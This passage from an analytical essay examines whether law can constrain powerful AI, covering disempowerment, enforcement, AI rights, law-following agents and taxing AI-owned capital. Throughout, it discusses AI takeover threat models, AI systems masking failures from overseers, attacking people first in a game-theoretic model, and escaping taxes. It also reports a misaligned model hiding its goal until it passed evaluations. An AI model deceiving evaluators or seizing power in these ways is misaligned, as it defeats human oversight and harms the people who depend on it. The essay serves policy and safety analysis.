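Higher payments to citizens would not fully solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution only shifts the burden onto the state. A government depends on its citizens when they live on wages and pay taxes. If they lived on government payments instead, that dependence would reverse, and the government could threaten to cut the payments.

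The treatment of pensioners is evidence on the other side. The US spends about a third of its federal budget on Social Security and Medicare, mostly for people who have stopped working. They vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cut their benefits. But they also live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and the state still needs those workers. A population in which nobody worked would have to rely much more on its votes. Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to matter less as politicians use AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones, and as police use it to stop protests before they grow.

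Hume noticed that a government can last for centuries while a group that owns much of the country's property has no share in political power, because people are attached to their old constitution. If the constitution gives that group even a small share of power, the group can gradually enlarge its share. This supports barring AI systems from public office early. It is less helpful against AI companies, because they already have some political influence through lobbyists.

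*Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that AI will keep improving while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds this assumption of uninterrupted progress in several of them. The assumption may be wrong, because AI needs chip factories, power stations and trade, all of which could fail if the economy or the political system broke down. A breakdown might give people a chance to regain control, but it might also be the kind of shock in which, according to Christiano, automated systems begin to fail together.

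A constitution could reserve half of the AI tax for citizens. In the middle row of the table, that would give them $5 trillion instead of $2 trillion, but the guarantee would depend on the courts' power to make the government pay. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions they make. Voters could use these measures as a warning while their votes still counted.

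### Acting before the coalition exists

Laws can address a dangerous coalition before it is strong enough to ignore them. An AI developer that might control an army in ten years has to obey a court order today. If the law limits which models the developer may train, who may use them and which government systems may run on them, the developer may never become strong enough to disobey. The threat of punishment only has to deter the people who would take the early steps toward that power.

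This reply is sound, but it depends on the state acting in time. Suppose the state will lose the ability to enforce such rules within the next ten years, and any date is equally likely. A law that takes three years to pass and put into effect has a 70 percent chance of being in time. If legislators first spend three years gathering evidence, the chance falls to 40 percent.

Waiting might still produce a better law. Suppose that, if it came in time, a law passed now would halve the danger and one passed after three years of study would remove 80 percent of it. If the first has a 70 percent chance of coming in time and the second has a 40 percent chance, acting now removes 35 percent of the danger on average and waiting removes 32 percent. If the date after which a law would be too late could fall anywhere in the next 20 years, those chances rise to 85 and 70 percent, so acting now removes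 42.5 percent and waiting removes 56 percent. People who agree about which laws would work can therefore disagree about whether to pass them yet, because they expect AI to advance at different speeds.

Deciding would be easier if governments could see the deadline coming, but a coalition that isn't yet strong enough to win has good reason to look weaker or more loyal than it is. Christiano warns that the signs may be poor for other reasons too. If people are good at correcting small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to alarm them before a very large one. In his slower scenario, people may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because AI systems will be working to make the figures look good.

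In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that large numbers of fast, expert AI systems could make the world hard for people to understand. Someone who puts an AI system to work today often has to understand the job quite well, but AI could take over that task too.

Governments may have more success measuring their own dependence on AI than guessing a coalition's intentions. A government could run its police, payments and power grid without advanced AI for one day each year. If it managed this easily in 2027 and failed in 2029, it would know it was losing the ability to refuse a coalition's demands. Running these tests and keeping enough trained people to pass them would cost money. Christiano thinks a large effort to reduce dependence on machines might be very expensive, which makes it likely governments will put it off.

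### Chips, power and people

Any coalition that relies on AI needs chips and electricity, and probably people to maintain them. Since large data centres are hard to hide, the law can require the owners to register their chips, admit inspectors and keep a way to cut the power.

These rules would work best against a secret project or an escaped AI system that needed somewhere to run. They would do less against AI systems already running in their customers' data centres, because those systems wouldn't have to acquire chips illegally. They would also do less against company leaders, who own their chips, and officials, who may control the inspectors.

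Cutting the power also becomes harder as the economy comes to rely on AI. US output is roughly $85 billion a day. If AI systems produce 1 percent of it, shutting them down for a week costs about $6 billion. If they produce 60 percent, it costs about $360 billion, and hospitals and food deliveries might stop as well. A government that would accept the smaller loss over a suspicious log file might demand proof of an attack before accepting the larger one, and by then it could be too late. It would do better to require that essential services be able to run without any particular AI system, so that shutting one down remains affordable.

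### Noticing a breach and refusing together

Law can also help people resist a coalition that the police can't defeat. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the legislature demands it. Within three hours, 190 of the 300 legislators had got into the building and voted to end martial law. Many soldiers had been slow to carry out their orders, and Yoon complied with the vote before morning.

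No court or police force defeated the army that night. The constitution gave soldiers, officials and the public the same clear test of whether they still owed the president obedience, much as the public standard gives Hadfield and Weingast's buyers a shared test. An equally clear rule for AI might forbid any military system that takes orders from one person without a second official's approval. Everyone would know what counted as breaking that rule, whereas people would argue about whether someone had broken a duty to use military AI "responsibly".

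But soldiers who did exactly as they were told might have kept the legislators out. If those soldiers had been machines, public agreement that the order was illegal would have mattered only if the machines had been designed to respect the law or the president had still needed people for something else. So law can coordinate resistance only while the people who resist can withhold something the government needs, and keeping humans in some essential posts therefore has a value that efficiency studies will not measure. A small number of AI companies could provide a similar check if the state needed all of them and their systems would not serve an illegal government.

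This kind of resistance is least useful against AI systems acting together. A president has to announce martial law, but AI systems could gain influence without any public act for people to react to.

### Strong enough to do harm, too weak to win

A coalition might be able to kill millions of people and still lose to the state. If its members expect to lose, punishment can deter them. Suppose a company leader values control of the country three times as much as what he would lose by going to prison. He will attempt a coup only if he thinks his chance of success is above 25 percent. Inspections and divided command of the army would deter him if they kept that chance at 10 percent, even though a coup would still be possible. They would not deter someone who had little left to lose, or who badly overestimated his chances.

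In his report, Carlsmith estimated a 13.5 percent chance that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power in ways that did more than $1 trillion of damage, and a 40 percent chance that this, if it happened, would end with humanity permanently losing power. These figures imply roughly an 8 percent chance of enormous damage that people survive and bring under control, and about a 5 percent chance of permanent defeat. He later raised his overall estimate considerably, so the ratio is more useful than the totals.

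If the ratio is even roughly right, the state could still enforce the law in many of the bad cases. After a failed attempt, people could also pass stricter rules. But a failed attempt can itself be a catastrophe, and trillions of dollars of damage might leave the state weaker when the next attempt came.

Christiano doubts that the state's ability to win an all-out war would protect people for long. He expects machines to win by easier means before they could defeat a united humanity. Countries are not united, and a coalition might act while two of them were fighting each other. Carl Shulman, who debated this with him in the comments, thought AI systems could also end up controlling some countries while people kept control of others.

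### Which parts of the risk regulation can move

The objection and the replies can be put into a simple formula. The chance of a catastrophe is

F × A + O

where F is the chance that a coalition stronger than the enforcers forms, A is the chance that it then acts and causes a catastrophe, and O is the chance of a catastrophe without such a coalition. The table uses invented figures for the next 20 years.

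| | F | A | O | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 20% | 30% | 4% | 10% |
| Rules that only prevent other catastrophes | 20% | 30% | 2% | 8% |
| Rules that also make a coalition less likely | 12% | 30% | 2% | 5.6% |
| One government project for all advanced AI | 30% | 30% | 1% | 10% |

The objection is about A. Once a coalition is stronger than the state, the threat of punishment can't make it less likely to act, so A stays at 30 percent in every row. A might be lower if the coalition's members had their own reasons to comply, and earlier rules about how developers train AI systems could affect whether they do.

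Regulation can still reduce the total from 10 percent to 5.6 percent in this example by changing F and O. Testing and security rules mostly lower O, because they stop terrorists and careless developers. Limits on who controls the strongest AI, and on what governments use it for, mostly lower F.

The bottom row shows how regulation could fail even if everyone obeyed it. A single government project reduces the risk of other catastrophes to 1 percent, but it also makes it easier for officials to become unbeatable, and the two effects cancel. A rule that cuts O from 4 percent to 2 percent does more harm than good if it raises F by more than about 7 percentage points.

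The weight this objection deserves depends mostly on F, the probability of a coalition stronger than the state. If F were 80 percent, the total risk without regulation would be 28 percent, and rules that only halved the risk of other catastrophes would reduce it to 26 percent. Someone who believes F is that high has good reason to think most proposed AI laws don't address the main risk, and to favour those that would keep such a coalition from forming.

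Gradual disempowerment fits the formula badly because it doesn't require a coalition to form or act. It belongs in O, but testing models for dangerous abilities would hardly affect it. If it made up half of O's 4 percent, rules that halved all the other dangers in O would reduce O only to 3 percent.

The 5.6 percent total also depends on the rules taking effect before a coalition is too strong to be bound by them. With the 70 percent chance from the ten-year example, F would average 14.4 percent and the total would be 6.3 percent, provided the rules against other catastrophes worked either way. Waiting another three years without improving the rules would raise the total to 7 percent.

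## Whether powerful AI systems would obey the law anyway

AI systems that no state could punish might still obey the law. They might need the law to deal with one another, they might gain more by trading with people than by robbing them, or their developers might have built them to refuse unlawful acts. These arguments are about systems much more capable than today's. Companies can still switch off the systems that exist now.

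### Needing the same law

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) argues that people should care more about whether future robots are law-abiding than about what the robots value. He compares a world of vastly more capable robots to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. A retiree has few skills to sell, so above all she needs the locals to respect her property. If the robots keep the peace with people by the same law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they own.

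AI systems might choose to have one law for everybody because stealing from people would make other owners less secure. Suppose AI systems own $1,000 trillion and people own $20 trillion. Taking everything people own would make the AI systems 2 percent richer on average. If the theft also raised each system's chance of later losing everything to theft by more than about 2 percentage points, the systems would lose more than they gained on average.

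This argument assumes there are many AI systems with separate property and conflicting goals. A single system, or a million copies with the same goals, would not need property law. One commenter on Hanson's post objected that the law would also have to stop anyone from centralising power.

AI systems could also keep a legal system that protects them but not people. If the rule were that only AI systems can own property, none of them would have to fear being excluded too. Taking people's property would then hardly raise their own risk, and they could keep the extra 2 percent. Hadfield and Weingast's model is consistent with this, since a legal order in it has to protect only those whose help it needs.

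Legal systems have often denied one group of people property rights while protecting those of another. In 1832 Georgia gave the Cherokee Nation's land to white citizens by lottery. The Cherokee had farms and a written constitution, and the US Supreme Court ruled that year that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Federal troops expelled them anyway in 1838, and thousands died. White Georgians went on buying and selling land under the protection of the courts. South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 barred black people from buying land in about 93 percent of the country, while white owners' titles remained secure.

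Portugal's Inquisition fits Hanson's argument better. It seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent, many of whom traded on credit. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) quotes the historian Pieter Emmer, who writes that lenders couldn't recover their money once the Inquisition had imprisoned a debtor, so foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. The seizures endangered other people's property, as Hanson's argument predicts, but the Inquisition continued them for well over a century.

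In Portugal, the victims' business was closely tied to everyone else's and traders could not easily tell who would be next, whereas in Georgia everyone knew whose land was safe. The distinction between people and AI systems would be at least as clear as the one in Georgia. If the strongest AI systems robbed people for being less capable, older, less capable systems might have more reason to fear being next. But the strongest systems could avoid alarming the others by choosing a different reason.

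Hanson thinks building AI systems with the right values is harder than relying on law. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he says it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which an older generation pays a younger one to keep particular loyalties than to prove that AI systems and all their successors will always be benevolent. A commenter replied that property is a social convention, which a new generation could drop. The post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* makes a different objection, that an AI wanting above all to please people would do far more for them than one that only traded with them. That is surely right, and it is a reason to try to build such an AI, but it doesn't help if the attempt fails.

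### Making trade worth more than war

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could give AI systems a reason to remain peaceful. In the conflict they describe, a company owns its AI system and will want to switch it off or retrain it if it pursues its own goals. Either would prevent the system from achieving those goals, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. In their payoff table, an attack by humans includes shutting the system down, and an attack by AI means permanently taking power from people.

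| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI system gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. It does better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

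Threatening to punish the AI system doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A peace treaty doesn't help either, because the winner of a war would leave no court in which to sue. A right not to be deleted would work only under some payoffs. Suppose people could keep exploiting the AI system but had to treat it well enough that it got 1,500 of the 5,000 that a one-sided attack is worth. It would then obey, since rebelling would bring only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no such deal would work, because the AI system would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

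Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time and sue if the buyer didn't provide it. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of only 3, but the two sides can keep trading, whereas an attack happens once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

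That calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that if the two sides valued later gains less, they would generally need more trades. But even endless trade might then not be worth more than an attack. If both sides trade once a year and value each year's gain 4 percent less than the year before's, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth only 75, and trade would have to bring in more than 200 a year to be worth more than 5,000. If the AI system also thought there was a 6 percent chance each year that people would break the arrangement and leave it with nothing, trade would have to bring in nearly 500 a year. So AI rights can keep the peace only if trade with people is large compared with what an AI system could seize.

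Each side also has to trust the other. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total. An AI system that thinks people are more than 50 percent likely to attack still does better to attack first. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights early would help, because it would show AI systems that people meant to trade.

The evidence from human affairs is mildly encouraging. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. They also cite the economist Saumitra Jha, who found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. Jha attributes this to the Muslim traders' links to overseas markets, which Hindus could neither copy nor seize. But AI systems might be able to both copy and seize whatever people have to offer.

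### When people have little left to sell

People could sell land and other resources to AI systems, but only once. After that, trade depends on human work. Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems might hire people even if they were better than people at every job. Suppose an AI system could repair a server, but doing so would use computing time worth $100 to it elsewhere. If a person will do the repair for $60, the AI system gains by hiring that person. Economists call this comparative advantage. It can persist however capable the AI system becomes, because the system's computing time becomes more valuable too.

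But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. If AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until it cost $150 to support a person for the length of the repair, the AI system wouldn't pay anyone enough to live on. Similarly, US horses could still do useful work in the 20th century, but that work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them, and the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if AI systems are short of energy, because people need energy too. They are more hopeful if the scarce resource is advanced chips, which people can live without.

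The destruction a war would cause could preserve peace even after trade had stopped mattering. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each would expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each side more than 40 percent. If AI systems had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2 percent of resources, they would expect about 93 percent from fighting. Peace would still be possible, but people could keep no more than about 7 percent. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could make war more damaging to AI systems by preparing to cripple chip production if they attacked.

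The rights could make AI systems more dangerous, because a system that can own property can buy computing power and political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not let AI systems copy or improve themselves freely, nor let them keep their activities private. A system that broke these rules could lose its property, but this penalty would work only while the state could still take the property away. Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AI systems that would risk something by fighting and gain something by trading. They write that we are "dead either way" if the first systems considered for rights are too powerful to meet these conditions.

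### Building AI that refuses unlawful orders

A system built to obey the law might do so even when it had nothing to gain. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law require this of AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. If an official told a law-following agent to tap a rival's phone without a warrant, it would refuse. It would also not use unlawful means to carry out a lawful task, such as finding out what the rival had said in public. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent without such limits an "AI henchman".

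They worry most about government. Officials are often immune from lawsuits, and a president can pardon people who commit crimes on his behalf. Human staff may still refuse an unlawful order because they fear prison or think it is wrong. A machine has neither motive unless somebody builds in a substitute. If machines had surrounded South Korea's parliament in December 2024, the legislators' ability to get in and end martial law would have depended on how those machines were designed.

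Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes the proposal's central innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons with full rights. Salib and Goldstein think duties can deter an AI system only if it has something to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues can answer this objection because their agents would obey the law out of a built-in motive, not to avoid a penalty. This works only if developers know how to produce that motive and people can check that it is there.

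#### Checking that it works

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before giving them any government power. Suppose testers give an agent 1,000 unlawful orders and it refuses them all. The testers can then be 95 percent confident that it would carry out fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such orders. If officials later gave it 10,000 such orders, it might still carry out as many as 30.

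Even this assumes that real orders resemble the ones in the test and that the agent isn't behaving well just to pass it. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately created a misaligned version of Claude, and the model reasoned that it should hide its true goal until it passed its evaluations.

Copies of a model also tend to fail together. Human guards with different consciences may respond differently to the same illegal order, but wording that persuades one copy of a model to obey it will probably persuade the others. A government could reduce this danger by using models from several developers, though models trained in similar ways may share weaknesses.

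Knowing the law is the easier part of obeying it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in law school exams in 2025, while GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022. But a commenter on the post *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI* objects that the deadly difficulty was always getting an AI to care about what people want, rather than to understand it.

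#### Bad laws

The commenter also objects that law is not always just or humane, and differs between countries. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required ordinary citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery. Many northerners refused, and some juries would not convict those who had helped people escape. Machines that rigorously obeyed that law would have made it much more effective.

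O'Keefe and colleagues would require AI systems to obey only a broad set of important laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe also wrote in an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, that AI systems need not follow every law. Developers could also build agents that refuse unlawful orders but don't volunteer to enforce every statute. These limits would avoid some of the harm from bad laws, but somebody would have to choose which laws counted.

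Even good laws can do harm if machines apply them without exception. Participants at the 2025 workshop noted that people dislike perfect enforcement of laws they support, such as speed limits. Legislators may have passed a strict rule expecting police to enforce it only in serious cases. But an agent that could ignore the law whenever it judged the result unreasonable would give much less protection against a coup. It might be sensible to give agents some discretion over minor rules and almost none over rules about who holds power.

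Some harms also break no law. An agent that obeyed every statute could still make each of the lawful budget cuts in the example of gradual disempowerment.

#### Who may change the law

If AI agents do whatever the law currently requires, anyone who controls the legislature can control them. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The government had kept all the Communist deputies away, and stormtroopers stood in the hall. A law-following agent would have had to decide whether the Act was valid, and if it decided that the Act was, it would have served the dictatorship from then on.

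Developers could instead train agents to follow the constitution as it stood on a set date. That would protect people from a later Enabling Act, but it would also prevent them from fixing a mistake in the old constitution. A slow procedure for changing the most important rules would be a compromise. Sweden's parliament, for example, can amend the country's fundamental laws only by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. Agents could refuse to recognise a change in who commands the army unless it had gone through such a procedure.

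Someone also has to interpret the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues think law has an advantage over morality because there are established ways to settle disputes about what it means. But workshop participants asked whether an agent should follow the literal wording of a statute or its purpose. If courts settle such questions, a government that packs the courts gains power over every law-following machine, while a private company has that power if it settles them when training its AI.

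AI systems could influence the law too, by advising legislators or paying lobbyists. Hanson worries that newcomers who can vote might overturn the law under which everyone else prospers. If AI systems could vote and copy themselves, they could quickly outnumber human voters.

### Harvesting from AI systems that own the capital

The answers to these questions would determine whether people could live on taxes paid by AI systems. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption while people still do most of the consuming. In the second stage of their analysis, AI systems own most of the capital and use much of what they produce for their own goals, so little of it is sold at retail, where a government could tax it. Avi-Yonah's tax on AI would treat a chatbot as a taxpayer while a company still owned it, whereas in the scenario considered here, no person needs to own the AI system or share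 its profits.

Korinek and Lockwood treat the AI systems as one entity that owns all the capital. Each year it spends part of its resources on its own goals, the government takes a share of the rest, and the remainder goes into growth. People live entirely on the government's share. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting from a growing tree, because if people take too much now, there will be less to take later.

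Let τ be the yearly tax rate, and let β be how much people value next year's well-being compared with this year's. A β of 0.96 means that they discount the future by about 4 percent a year. After t years of tax, the harvest is proportional to τ(1 − τ)^t, because each year's tax leaves less to grow. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the best rate is the one that maximises

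ln τ/(1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)²

The first term is the benefit of taking a larger share each year, and the second is the loss from slower growth. Their sum is largest when τ = 1 − β, which is 4 percent. In this version, that rate doesn't depend on how fast AI capital grows before tax, because two effects cancel. Faster growth makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes future people richer, so they need the savings less.

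Suppose the AI entity starts with $100 trillion of capital, which grows by 20 percent a year after its own spending but before tax. By the end of the first year it has $120 trillion. A 4 percent tax takes $4.8 trillion, about $600 for each person in the world, and leaves $115.2 trillion.

| Yearly tax rate | Harvest in year 1 | Harvest in year 11 | Harvest in year 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $6.7 trillion | $38 trillion |
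| 4% | $4.8 trillion | $20 trillion | $81 trillion |
| 10% | $12 trillion | $26 trillion | $56 trillion |
| 20% | $24 trillion | $16 trillion | $11 trillion |

The 10 percent tax raises more than the 4 percent tax for the first 15 years and less from then on. The 20 percent tax takes more than the year's growth, so the capital shrinks. At 1 percent, people would wait about 45 years before they received more than they would at 4 percent.

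The rate sounds low because it applies to the whole stock of capital, but the $4.8 trillion is 24 percent of that capital's $20 trillion growth. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that corporate income tax could be a starting point, since it already taxes legal entities that aren't human. But it lets companies deduct depreciation and interest, which largely exempts the normal return on capital, and the harvest would have to tax that return.

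The 4 percent figure also depends on how quickly extra money loses value to people as they become richer. Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11 percent with the same 20 percent growth and a common alternative assumption under which money loses value faster. The rate is higher because people who expect to be much richer later take more now.

#### A tax that the taxpayer cannot refuse

In this model, the AI entity decides only how much to spend on its own goals. It can't hide its capital, move it abroad or refuse to pay the tax. The tax rate depends on human patience because only human preferences count in setting it.

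The AI system would have a strong reason to refuse the tax if it could. The model assumes that it values its own spending much as people value consumption. If it were also as patient as people are, it would make a one-time sacrifice of as much as 62 percent of its capital to be free of a 4 percent tax forever. If it discounted the future by 10 percent a year, it would give up at most 31 percent. So a very patient AI system would invest the most and generate the most tax revenue, but it would also gain the most from ending the tax.

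Hanson's argument supports this tax less than it supports property rights. AI systems that respected each other's property might also respect people's, but they could see a yearly payment to people as theft. People would be in a better position if they already owned some of the capital when AI systems took over the rest. A public wealth fund with a fifth of the capital in the example would start with $20 trillion, and its income would come from property, like any other owner's. The AI systems could still exclude people from their law, but they would have to seize people's property instead of just refusing to pay a tax.

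Trade with people could make some tax worth paying for AI systems. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because the country would lose their business. AI systems would have a similar reason to accept a moderate tax. Suppose trade with people is worth $2 trillion a year to them and would end if they refused to pay. Ignoring what they might lose in a conflict, they would pay up to $2 trillion, but not $4.8 trillion. That limit would fall as human work lost its value, which is also when people would come to depend on the tax.

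A law-following AI system would pay taxes even if people had nothing to offer it, provided tax law was among the laws it had to obey. But it could use every lawful means to pay less, as companies do now. It might move its capital to a country that didn't tax it, or persuade legislators to cut the rate to 1 percent. To prevent this, developers would have to build in limits on lobbying and tax avoidance as well as a refusal to commit crimes.

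Korinek and Lockwood also consider an AI system whose owner designed it to benefit people. It would spend nothing on goals of its own and would give people the same 4 percent of its resources each year without any tax. People would then depend completely on the design, because a government too weak to collect the tax would also be too weak to correct the system if it stopped giving people resources.
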